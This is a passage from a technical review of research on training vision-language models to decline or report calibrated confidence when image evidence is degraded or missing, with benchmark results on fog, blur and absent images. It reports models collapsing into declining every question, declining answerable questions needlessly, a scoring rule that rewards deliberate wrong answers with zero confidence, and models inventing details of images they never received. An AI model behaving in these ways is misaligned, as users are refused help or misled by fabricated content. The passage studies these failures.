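The three-way reward can also make a model decline too often. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and refusals, and all of these groups made the model more likely to decline. In one setting, the model soon declined every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

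Che and colleagues explain how this can happen even when the model knows many of the answers. Suppose the model first decides whether to answer, and answers with probability $\sigma(v)$. If its answer is right with probability $p$ and an error costs $L$ points, answering earns $m = p - (1-p)L$ on average. The expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$, and its slope with respect to $v$ is

$$\sigma'(v)\,m, \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1 - \sigma(v)\big)$$

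If every question had its own $v$, training would raise $v$ where answering gains points on average and lower it elsewhere, which is Chow's rule. But a network shares parameters across questions, so part of $v$ moves for all of them. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% on the rest, and an error loses 4.5 points. Answering then gains an average of 0.45 points on the first half and loses 3.4 on the second. The shared part of $v$ therefore falls, and the model also starts declining questions it could answer.

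The model could recover by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart, but the factor $\sigma'(v)$ slows this down because a model that rarely answers gets few examples of answers being rewarded. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent such drift from the reference model, but its slope, $\sigma'(v)(v - v_0)$, contains the same shrinking factor ($v_0$ is the reference model's value). The penalty averages over the responses of the model in training, so answers that the model has stopped giving barely affect it. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, the penalty for declining all of them is at most $-\beta \ln 0.12$, or 0.02 points with $\beta = 0.01$. Answering all of them loses about 1.5 points per question in the example. Reversing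 the direction of the KL divergence would fix this, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but standard training doesn't do this.

Meanwhile the average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual text questions. On 500 held-out questions that the model usually got right, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, although it was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training set, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

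Che and colleagues designed the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points. The model declined by choosing a particular first word, and they didn't test refusals in free wording. But answering everything can easily lose points by accident. The untrained Llama model in the KARL table, for example, averages −0.17 points per question under the three-way reward. Answering everything would also lose points on a set of photographs with many illegible signs and a large penalty for errors, and the model might then stop reading signs that it can read.

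### How group normalization erases the penalty

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem. Suppose a group contains one answer and seven refusals. The answer's advantage is $+\sqrt 7$, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because the size of the penalty cancels out. Che and colleagues prove that, once answers are this rare, training favors answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, whatever $L$ is. With $L = 4.5$, Chow's threshold is 82%, so the model learns to answer questions that it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, even though it should decline them.

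For a lost detail, group normalization can cancel the effect of the penalty's size even when answers are common. If the model always makes the same guess, the answers in a group are either all right or all wrong. The group then contains only two different rewards, one for declining and one for guessing, and normalization removes the size of the gap between them. Training therefore favors guessing when the guess is right more than half the time, the same threshold that preference training gets from perfectly consistent raters. For example, the model guesses the dose on the medicine label correctly 60% of the time. With a 9-point penalty for errors, guessing loses 3 points on average, but training with group normalization still favors it. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem.

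### Training confidence and declining later

Che and colleagues address this problem by taking declining out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. In use, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold, so developers can change how heavily errors count without retraining.

To make the reports honest, they use the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between the report and the outcome:

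$$(Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model's reading of a digit is right 40% of the time.

| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The average penalty is lowest when the report equals the true chance of being right. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

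Training with the Brier score also benefits from the averaging that causes problems in preference training. If 70% of the signs that look the same to the model read BAKERY, the model gets the best average score by reporting 70% confidence in that guess.

On its own, though, the Brier score rewards sabotage. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence gets no penalty, while one that honestly reports 40% averages a penalty of 0.24. Training therefore has to reward right answers as well. RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. The honest model then averages $0.40 - 0.24 = 0.16$ points, and the sabotaging model gets 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this works because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. With a logarithmic penalty, which is also strictly proper,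 the honest model would average −0.27 and sabotage would again score higher. Che and colleagues recommend giving more than 1 point for a right answer, because with exactly 1 the incentive to improve vanishes on questions the model almost never gets right.

In their 1.5-billion-parameter text model, this training raised the share of questions that cleared the threshold from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. However, a small added classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words, which could be harder. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces, so a model that always says 90% or more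 never gets a reward for saying 40%.

### Confidence in what the image shows

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained vision-language models to state their confidence in words. The model describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then reasons toward an answer and rates its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is closer to the lower one. For example, a visual confidence of 20% and a reasoning confidence of 90% combine to 33%.

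They train the overall confidence with the Brier score. Visual confidence is harder, because nobody has labelled which descriptions are correct. As a substitute, they compute

$$\log D - \log H$$

Here $D$ measures how much the model's word probabilities change when 80% of the image patches are masked, and $H$ is the average uncertainty of those probabilities. The value is high when the description depends on the image and the model is sure of its words.

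This should catch a shop name the model would have given without the image. It might not catch a name the model inferred from loaves in the window, because masking the loaves also changes the guess. On 1,500 descriptions judged by Gemini 3 Pro, the estimate ranked a correct description above an incorrect one 74.6% of the time, so it is a rough guide at best.

The training worked well on the 13 benchmarks, most of them about mathematics, diagrams or science. It cut Qwen3-VL-4B's calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098, while RLCR reached 0.167 with slightly lower accuracy. Asking for two confidences without supervising the visual one gave almost the same error as RLCR.

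Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one benchmark. Average confidence was still 70% for the untrained model, but it was 53% for the model trained with RLCR and 22% for the model trained with their method. With the images present, their model averaged 83%. Its stated confidence therefore responds to missing evidence, but a missing image is much easier to notice than 3-pixel letters.

In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) train a model on clean and corrupted copies of the same image. The model answers the same question about both copies and loses reward unless its confidence is lower for the corrupted copy by a margin that grows with the damage. A second term rewards higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two terms together reduced average calibration error from 0.330 to 0.284.

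It is doubtful that the model learned to judge what it could see. Before these terms were added, its accuracy was 63.0% on clean images and 61.8% on severely corrupted ones, so the corruption rarely hid anything the questions depended on. The calibration error also fell about as much on clean images as on corrupted ones. Because the model was overconfident on both, training that generally lowered its confidence would produce the same result. A fair test would need corruption that hides the details required to answer the questions.

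### Scoring perception and confidence separately

A model can reach the right final answer through bad reasoning, so *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) uses a small reward model to score each of three steps: describing the image, judging whether the description is enough to act on, and responding. The reward model's training set has 3,000 examples, half of which contain a planted fault in either the description or the judgment. In one faulty example, the description wrongly says the lettering on some baseball uniforms is too blurred to read. Such examples should teach the reward model to give lower scores to false claims of illegibility, which a reward for caution alone would encourage.

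They compared this with a reward model that was given the same examples but scored only the outcome. "Ambiguous" in the table is the share of 931 ambiguous cases in which the model declined because the image was ambiguous. A refusal for any other reason counted as wrong.

| Model | Training | Clear images, accuracy | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | None | 47.42% | 48.66% |
| | Outcome scored | 54.67% | 48.34% |
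| | Steps scored | 54.08% | 61.55% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.08% | 58.97% |
| | Outcome scored | 62.58% | 55.42% |
| | Steps scored | 63.17% | 63.59% |

Scoring the steps led both models to decline more appropriately, but scoring the outcome did not. Needless declining stayed fairly low. On clear, safe images, the Qwen model declined 4.8% of the time after step scoring and 11.7% after outcome scoring.

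The exact figures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Under the rubric for needless declining, the untrained Qwen model declined 21.8% of the ambiguous cases, less than half the rate in the table. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The ambiguity here concerns meaning and safety. A typical training image shows unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. Enlarging the photograph wouldn't show which, so these cases resemble details absent from the image. The method has a weakness with details lost when the image is shrunk, because the reward model has to judge whether "the sign is illegible" is a faithful description. If it receives the same shrunken image, it can confirm that the letters are unreadable at that size, but it can't determine whether a closer look would have revealed them.

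### When a closer look pays

A model that can crop, zoom or ask for another photograph has an alternative to both guessing and declining. Let $g$ be the average score of the better of those two, so $g$ is 0 or $p - (1-p)L$, whichever is higher. Suppose a closer look costs $k$ points in time and computation. With probability $q$ it makes the detail legible, and otherwise it leaves the model where it was. Looking then earns $q + (1-q)g - k$, which is more than $g$ if

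$$q(1 - g) > k$$

If the model guesses a digit correctly 40% of the time and $L = 1$, declining is better than guessing, so $g = 0$. A crop that carries a 0.1-point penalty and works 80% of the time scores 0.7 on average. If mud covers the digit, $q$ is zero and the crop only loses 0.1 points. If the model already reads the digit correctly 95% of the time, $g$ is 0.9 and the crop isn't worthwhile. Raising the error penalty to 9 points lowers $g$ to 0.5 and makes the crop worthwhile again.

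A closer look has to bring new evidence. *Reflect-R1* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reconsider its answers about long videos without showing it anything more, and the model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 48.6% to 42.0%. The paper's own system fetches additional frames, and reconsidering raised its accuracy on that benchmark by 2.8 points. One of the system's training stages uses the three-way reward, because the model sees only a few frames at that stage and would otherwise have to guess.

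### Learning when to look

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VisionThink*, trained a model that starts with a shrunken image and can request the full-size one. With no penalty for requests, it learned to request every time. When they deducted 0.1 points from correct answers that used the full-size image, it stopped requesting altogether. They attribute this to lucky guesses from blurry images. By the formula above, many requests should still be worthwhile with a penalty of 0.1, so this may be another case of a tendency shared across questions overriding the best choice for each one.

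Their solution bases the penalty on where a group's right answers came from. If fewer than 20% came from the small image, answering without a request loses 0.1 points. Otherwise, requesting loses 0.1. Lucky guesses can still trigger the wrong penalty. If half the responses in a group guess a digit with 40% accuracy, and the other half request the large image and are always right, about 29% of the right answers come from guesses. The rule then penalizes requests, although requesting still earns 0.9 points on average and guessing earns 0.4.

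Other models choose which region to enlarge. Two common tests are V\*, which consists of questions about small details in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which has 4K and 8K versions. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) explains that each HR-Bench question appears four times with the options in a different order, which makes lucky guesses easier to spot. The zooming model in *S1-VL* (2026) scored 92.7% on V\*. On HR-Bench, reinforcement learning raised its score from 85.0% to 91.4% at 4K and from 85.1% to 93.5% at 8K.

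Above all, a crop should include the right region. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) built images from grids of muffins and chihuahuas so that they knew exactly where the model should look. Of the crop measures they tried, the share of the needed region inside the crop best predicted success. A crop that is somewhat too large is therefore safer than one that cuts off part of what the model needs to see.

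### Looking without reading

A model can zoom in on the right place and still guess. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited a 45-megapixel street photograph to make versions in which a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. DeepEyes, a model trained to zoom, enlarged the whole remote and then said the close-up confirmed that it was a smartphone. Given only the close-up in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote", so the detail had reached the language model, which hadn't used it in the first conversation.

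Rewarding the final answer can't correct this habit when each photograph stands alone, because guessing "smartphone" is usually right. Lin and colleagues therefore train on sets of up to three versions of a photograph that differ only in one small object. A model that ignores the object can't get a whole set right by giving the same answer each time. For each response, they use the advantage

$$A = (1 + \lambda w)(c - \bar c)$$

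where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar c$ is the average for the other responses to the same version, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight $w$. The weight is the product of the model's accuracies on the other versions. If the model says "smartphone" every time, $c$ equals $\bar c$ in every version, so the guess gains nothing. Right answers count most when the model already gets the other versions right, because they then complete the set.

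They tested the method on 762 sets of three, made from photographs of 21 to 120 megapixels. The edited object typically covered 0.0075% of the picture, or about 58 by 58 pixels in a 45-megapixel photograph.

| Training | Sets with all three versions right |
|---|---|
| Weighted by the other versions | 63.3% |
| GRPO on each version separately | 59.3% |
| GRPO with all versions in one group | 52.6% |

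The gain over ordinary GRPO is only 4 points, but it seems to come from reading the image more accurately. The model zoomed in on the object about as often as one trained without the weight, but identified it correctly more often. The advantage over training without the weight disappeared when Lin and colleagues took the weight from unrelated photographs.

A score of 63.3% on whole sets corresponds to about 86% on single versions if errors are independent, so it is closer to the HR-Bench results than it looks. Their larger model, with 27 billion parameters, outperformed Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna on these sets, even when those models had the same zoom tool and used their highest thinking level. Both are smaller commercial models, so the result doesn't show how the largest ones would do.

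Lin and colleagues do not reward declining, but their sets would suit a reward that does. Under the three-way reward, a model that gives the same answer to all three versions is right once and wrong twice, so it scores $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, while a model that declines all three scores 0. Luck would no longer make guessing look better than it is, and a model that zoomed in and read the object correctly each time would score 3.

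### Asking for a better photograph

If the camera shook or a thumb covered the label, a crop can't help, and the model has to ask for a new picture. A retake can have a high $q$ when a crop's $q$ is zero, but the user has to make the effort $k$.

For some users that drawback is serious. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) studied how blind and low-vision people use vision-language models to identify products. Participants wanted better guidance on retaking photographs, and suggested feedback on lighting before the shot, camera angle during it, and image quality afterward. "The label is too blurred to read" is therefore less useful to them than an answer that also explains how to fix the blur. But some people with several disabilities find it hard to hold a camera steady or aim it, and for them another request for a sharper picture may be no better than a refusal.

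## Tests of finished models on degraded, blank and missing images

A model can request a sharper photograph only if it detects that the one it has isn't good enough. To test whether finished models do this, researchers remove visual evidence step by step and record when the answers go wrong and when the model starts to express doubt.

### Thickening fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photographs. They used a standard physical formula for the brightness $I$ of a point in the picture:

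$$I = Jt + B(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

Here $J$ is the point's brightness in clear air, $B$ is the brightness of the fog, $z$ is the distance from the camera and $t$ is the share of the light that gets through. The visibility $V$ is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. Fauzan and Surya used eight visibilities, from 250 meters down to 1.95, each half the previous one. Software estimated the distances from the photographs, so the visibilities in meters are approximate.

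The median scene was 13.8 meters away. At a visibility of 250 meters, 81% of the light from that distance gets through. At a visibility of 7.8 meters, only 0.1% does, which is less than the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store. Thick fog therefore removes an object's details from the image itself, and a person can't recover them either. The objects were also much larger than a distant shop sign. Each covered at least 3% of its picture, and a red box drawn over the fog marked its position.

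Five small open models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, had to identify the object in the box from four options. (Two of them saw only the first 400 or 600 scenes.) In separate runs, a fifth option let the model decline. It read either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
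|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

The other models' accuracy fell over the same range. In the thickest fog, all five were at or near 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, yet four of them still had an average internal confidence of 68 to 84%. Their stated confidence ranged from 61 to 100%. The internal confidence of the fifth model, SmolVLM2, fell along with its accuracy but was too low even on clear images, and the model never produced a usable stated confidence.

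To measure the delay, Fauzan and Surya compared the visibility at which accuracy had fallen halfway to chance with the visibility at which confidence had done the same. In the four confident models, internal confidence never fell that far, so Fauzan and Surya report only a minimum lag, a factor of 6.2 in visibility. The true lag has no upper limit, because even thicker fog wouldn't have lowered these models' confidence. On a plain gray image containing only the red box, their internal confidence was 69 to 84%, almost exactly what it was in the thickest fog.

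A model that is 80% confident without any evidence strongly favors one option for reasons unrelated to the picture, such as a tendency to pick a certain letter or a common object. Preference training could produce such a tendency, as in the example where a 70% majority for BAKERY became a probability of 99.98%, but so could other kinds of training.

### How the wording changes the result

The same four models chose "too unclear" for 85 to 97% of the questions at 7.8 meters. Averaged over questions, the share of "too unclear" answers rose about as fast as accuracy fell, or slightly faster. The models could therefore respond to the state of the image when they had an option for reporting it.

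Qwen3-VL-4B declined some questions needlessly, which the average does not show. At 15.6 meters, it identified 74% of the objects when it had to choose, but it picked "too unclear" for 64% when that option was available. It therefore declined at least 38% of all the questions even though it would have answered them correctly. Lucky guesses can account for only about 9 percentage points of that.

"I don't know" worked about as well as "too unclear" for two of the models and slightly less well for a third. Qwen3-VL-2B chose it much less often, as the table shows. In a second set of images, which simulated clear ocean water instead of fog, it never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions, even when its accuracy was at chance. SmolVLM2 declined too often, choosing "too unclear" for 96% of the questions about clear images. A high rate of declining in fog is therefore informative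 only when compared with the rate without fog.

On 300 of the scenes, Fauzan and Surya told two models to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear for them to be sure, but this didn't help. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B still stated an average confidence of 96%, with an accuracy of 22%.

With yes-or-no questions, the models almost stopped declining to answer. When asked whether the object in the box was, say, a bicycle, the four confident models chose "too unclear" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 meters. In the thickest fog they answered no to almost everything, with an internal confidence of 92 to 100%. "No" may stand in for "I can't see one". Many of the training experiments relied on POPE's yes-or-no questions, which are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will decline to read a sign.

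A user who asks what a sign says doesn't usually offer "too unclear to read" as a possible answer, so the fog results probably overstate how often these models would give that answer unprompted.

### Confidence when some evidence remains

Confidence can be too high on average and still be useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for chance. Fauzan and Surya measured the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence on foggy images and found 98% at a visibility of 62.5 meters, 89% at 15.6 meters and 53% at 1.95 meters.

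The last figure sounds worse than it is, because when no evidence is left, the right answers are lucky guesses and no signal could separate them from the wrong ones. A good signal could still drop to about 25% for all the answers, but the model's internal confidence did not do so.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names. The photographs had six kinds of damage, including blur, compression and poor light, at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87 and 90% in every condition. The AUROC was usually close to 50% for stated confidence and above 90% for internal confidence.

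The gap is large, but some of these figures depend on very few mistakes. On undamaged photographs, the model got 99 of 100 right, so the AUROC of 92% rests on a single wrong answer. The comparison is more convincing under severe glare, where the model made 13 errors and the AUROC was 91% for internal confidence and 69% for stated confidence.

Severe darkness was the exception. With brightness cut to 15% and noise added, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while internal confidence fell by only 6 percentage points and stated confidence by 3. This matches the result in thick fog.

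A follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested a larger model from the same family. Both models ran in a compressed form that uses 4 bits per parameter. The average AUROC of internal confidence, which is based on the model's probabilities, rose from 80% at 2 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion. The average for stated confidence rose only from 61% to 69%.

Internal confidence can then be used to decide which questions a model answers. Ferdous chose a cutoff that let each model answer 90% of the questions about undamaged photographs, and applied the same cutoff to damaged ones. Under severe darkness, the larger model answered 39% of the questions and got all of them right. The smaller model was less reliable, answering 65% of the questions under severe glare and getting 12% of the full set wrong.

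The larger model's success on darkened photographs doesn't contradict the fog results. It could still identify 80% of the dishes when it had to answer, so the photographs still gave it some evidence to be uncertain about. The darkness result is also not very stable. The full-precision 2-billion-parameter model was 22% accurate in the first study and 60% accurate in the second, with the same degradation settings and number of photographs. Differences in the prompts or in how a program matched answers to options might explain the gap, but it is still reason enough not to rely on either number.

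For one of the six kinds of damage, Ferdous shrank the photographs to 15% of their width and height and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail much as happens with a small sign. Qwen2-VL-2B still named 92% of the dishes in the first study, because a plate of food that fills the frame remains recognizable without fine detail. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a model handles a detail that disappears while the rest of the picture stays clear.

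### Removed, damaged and contradictory evidence

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built the *MM-AQA* benchmark, described in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, from college-level questions about images and questions about long documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable by altering the image, the document or the question itself, often leaving the rest of the input clear. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the resulting 2,079 examples.

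With ordinary prompts, the models declined between 1 and 5% of the unanswerable questions about images. Adding a clause that spelled out consequences for wrong answers had a strong effect:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary prompt | With the clause | Answerable questions right, ordinary prompt | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
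| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

With another prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. It declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and answered 64.3% of the answerable ones correctly, so declining more often did not reduce its correct answers overall.

The way Madhusudhan and colleagues built the benchmark also suggests that models can identify these gaps when asked about them. They accepted an altered question automatically only if two vision-language models both labeled it unanswerable, and sent disagreements to people. Those two models came from the same families as the models that later answered nearly all such questions.

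The paper concludes that models decline when evidence is absent but try to work around evidence that is degraded or contradictory. Its detailed results, which come from Sonnet 4.5 with the clause and step-by-step reasoning, support this only in part:

| Source | Change | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Question asks for something the image can't show | 78.5% |
| | Question has several defensible readings | 45.8% |
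| | Image blurred, darkened or partly covered by bars | 43.3% |
| | Parts of the image masked or cropped away | 26.2% |
| Documents | Pages hidden or figures masked or blurred | 86.4% |
| | Numbers or tables corrupted | 71.4% |
| | Question or table altered so that no inference works | 64.8% |
| | Contradictory note added | 37.6% |

For images, the model declined less often when evidence was missing than when it was degraded. The difference is about 17 percentage points, based on 80 and 60 questions, so it could shrink in a larger test. For documents, the category where the model declined most mixes missing evidence (hidden pages) with degraded evidence (blurred figures).

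In their appendix, Madhusudhan and colleagues offer a better explanation, that models decline when the problem is obvious from the input. Heavy blur over a whole picture is easy to notice, but a chart without its axis labels can look complete, and the question about it sounds ordinary. An illegible sign in a sharp street photograph would be among the least obvious problems, because the photograph looks fine and the question makes sense.

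### Predicting failure before answering

Some models predict that they will do worse on degraded images. Kim and Moon tested this in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (November 2026). They showed models three example questions with images at one level of degradation, asked how many of 100 similar questions the models would get right, and compared the predicted fall in accuracy with the real one.

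Of the 25 open models tested, 24 predicted that their accuracy would fall on blurred images, and 23 predicted a fall on covered images. For blurred images, 23 models overestimated the drop, and for covered images 18 did, often predicting an accuracy of zero. Their actual accuracy fell only to the level of guessing, which is well above zero on multiple-choice questions.

This result is consistent with the fog results, although the two seem opposite. The four confident models in the fog study were all among these 25, and 23 of the 25 predicted too large a drop under blur, so at least two of the four must have done so.

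Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on sharp images and 25% of the time on badly blurred ones. Before answering, it predicts that its accuracy will be 90% on sharp images and 0% on blurred ones, a drop of 90 points when the actual drop is 55. It then answers 100 questions about blurred images with 80% confidence in each answer. It gets 25 right, which is more than the zero it predicted for the set but far fewer than the 80 implied by its confidence in the individual answers.

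A calibrated model couldn't show this mismatch, because its average confidence would have to equal its forecast. These models seem to produce the two numbers in different ways. A request for a forecast draws attention to the blurred examples. A multiple-choice question only requires picking the best option, and the model's probabilities then concentrate on one of the four. Like the request for a forecast, the "too unclear" option probably works because it makes image quality part of the question.

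Some problems were less visible to the models. As the number of objects in a picture grew, all 27 open models predicted a smaller drop in counting accuracy than they showed. GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon chose as a typical model, also predicted too small a drop when they lowered the resolution of charts. Lower resolution is closest to the shop sign example. A small image can look clean even when its labels are illegible, so the model may have fewer signs of a problem than it would with a blurred image.

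Models were also bad at predicting which tasks would be hard for them. Kim and Moon compared the tasks in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models' predictions identified the harder task 52% of the time, close to chance, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. Training three models to predict their own accuracy corrected their overall tendency to overestimate it but didn't reliably help them identify their weaknesses.

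For each task, Kim and Moon also averaged the probabilities of each model's answers over five questions, without telling the model whether it was right. These averages had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the model's strengths and weaknesses relative to other models, compared with 0.12 for the predictions made in advance. The correlation of 0.26 is weak, but this is another case in which a model's internal confidence was more informative than what it said.

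### Questions without an image

The most extreme test leaves out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them as text alone. A reply counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence in the data. With this instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time.

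A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate sharply. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the API, but adding that line largely removed the difference. The rate therefore depends on the surrounding software and prompt as well as the model.

The invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it invented a reminder to check the date on the milk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented an apology.

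Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks without their images or videos. Four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Lucky guesses explain part of this. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where a model that normally scores 80% would keep 62.5% of its score by guessing at random. But the models also did better than chance. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without images and 76% with them, while random guessing would get 25%.

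When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were there, and uses cues in the question that it otherwise ignores. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that counts only right answers would give the model a higher score for behaving as if it could see the image. Kalai and colleagues similarly criticize tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

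A missing image should be easier for a model to notice than an illegible shop sign in a photo, because the photo still supplies hundreds of vectors that mostly describe the street accurately. The mirage results show that models will invent visual details without visual evidence, but the 60% figure can't be used to estimate how often they would invent the text of a sign. The models tested also date from late 2025.

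Developers have begun to run related tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an evaluation of "input hallucinations", in which the model invents content from inputs it never received. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, one part has 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. A missing attachment can be a document or spreadsheet as well as a photograph, so this test covers more than mirages, and it doesn't measure them separately.

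### Small details in current models

The newest models are much better at finding small details than the models in the fog study. Kim and Moon tested six commercial models on 418 small-detail questions from V\* and HR-Bench. GPT-6.1 Terra answered 94% correctly, although it had predicted before seeing the questions that this would be its worst task. The open models averaged about two-thirds correct.

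The strongest commercial models tended to underestimate their overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5's prediction was 18 percentage points too low, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 12 points too low. Of the 26 open models in the same comparison, 23 overestimated theirs. Whatever causes small open models to overestimate their vision doesn't seem to affect every model that has gone through modern training.

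These questions were multiple-choice or expected a short reply, and none invited the model to decline. We therefore can't tell from them whether GPT-6.1 Terra would admit it couldn't see the answer in the 6% of cases it gets wrong. The reading exam by Vohra and Xu is closer to a test of this, because two current models recognized that the smallest codes were unreadable, but nothing around those codes suggested a plausible answer. A blurred sign above a window full of bread would be a harder test of honesty, because the model could guess from the bread that the sign says "bakery".

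### Which stage of training is responsible

Tests of finished models can't show whether preference training taught a model to answer confidently without evidence, because each stage of its training could have done so. A finished model has been trained on text, captioned images, example answers and preferences, and often with reinforcement learning as well.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that mirages arise when a model learns to answer questions about images, because it can often predict the answer from the question alone. They acknowledge that this is an inference that controlled training experiments would have to test. In one such experiment, which supports their view, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary questions with the right images, without any preference pairs, and mirages became nearly universal. Preference training is therefore not needed to produce mirages, though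 it could still make them more or less common.

Isolating the effect of preference training requires comparing versions of one model from just before and just after that stage. Different finished models differ in too many other ways. GPT-6.1 Terra and GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, also have different vision encoders, sizes and training data.

Most comparisons of this kind concern text. The language models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* were more overconfident after preference optimization than before. Madhusudhan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer. Both results suggest that later training stages are a source of overconfidence, but neither involves a detail a model fails to see.

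In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that in language models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. This is what one would expect if preference training pushed the probabilities toward the extremes, but the study compared the two only in finished models, so it can't show what the probabilities were before preference training. In the small vision-language models that Ferdous tested, however, internal confidence was better than stated confidence at identifying wrong answers.

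The experiments that used preference pairs to teach a vision-language model to decline to answer compared the same model before and after training. But researchers chose those pairs for that purpose, so the results don't show how the preference data companies use affects a model.

The fog study's method would suit the missing experiment because it needs only the probabilities of the answer letters, which a developer can measure at every stage of training. The developer could save copies of a model after it learns from captions, after it learns from example answers, and after preference training. Each copy would then answer the same questions about a shop sign that shrinks until it is illegible while the rest of the street stays sharp. If the earliest copy were already confident about illegible signs, preference training would at most have preserved that confidence. If confidence rose only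 in the last copy, and the smallest sign the model could read stayed the same size, preference training would be the likely cause.

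## Studies of whether a model's internal states register missing evidence

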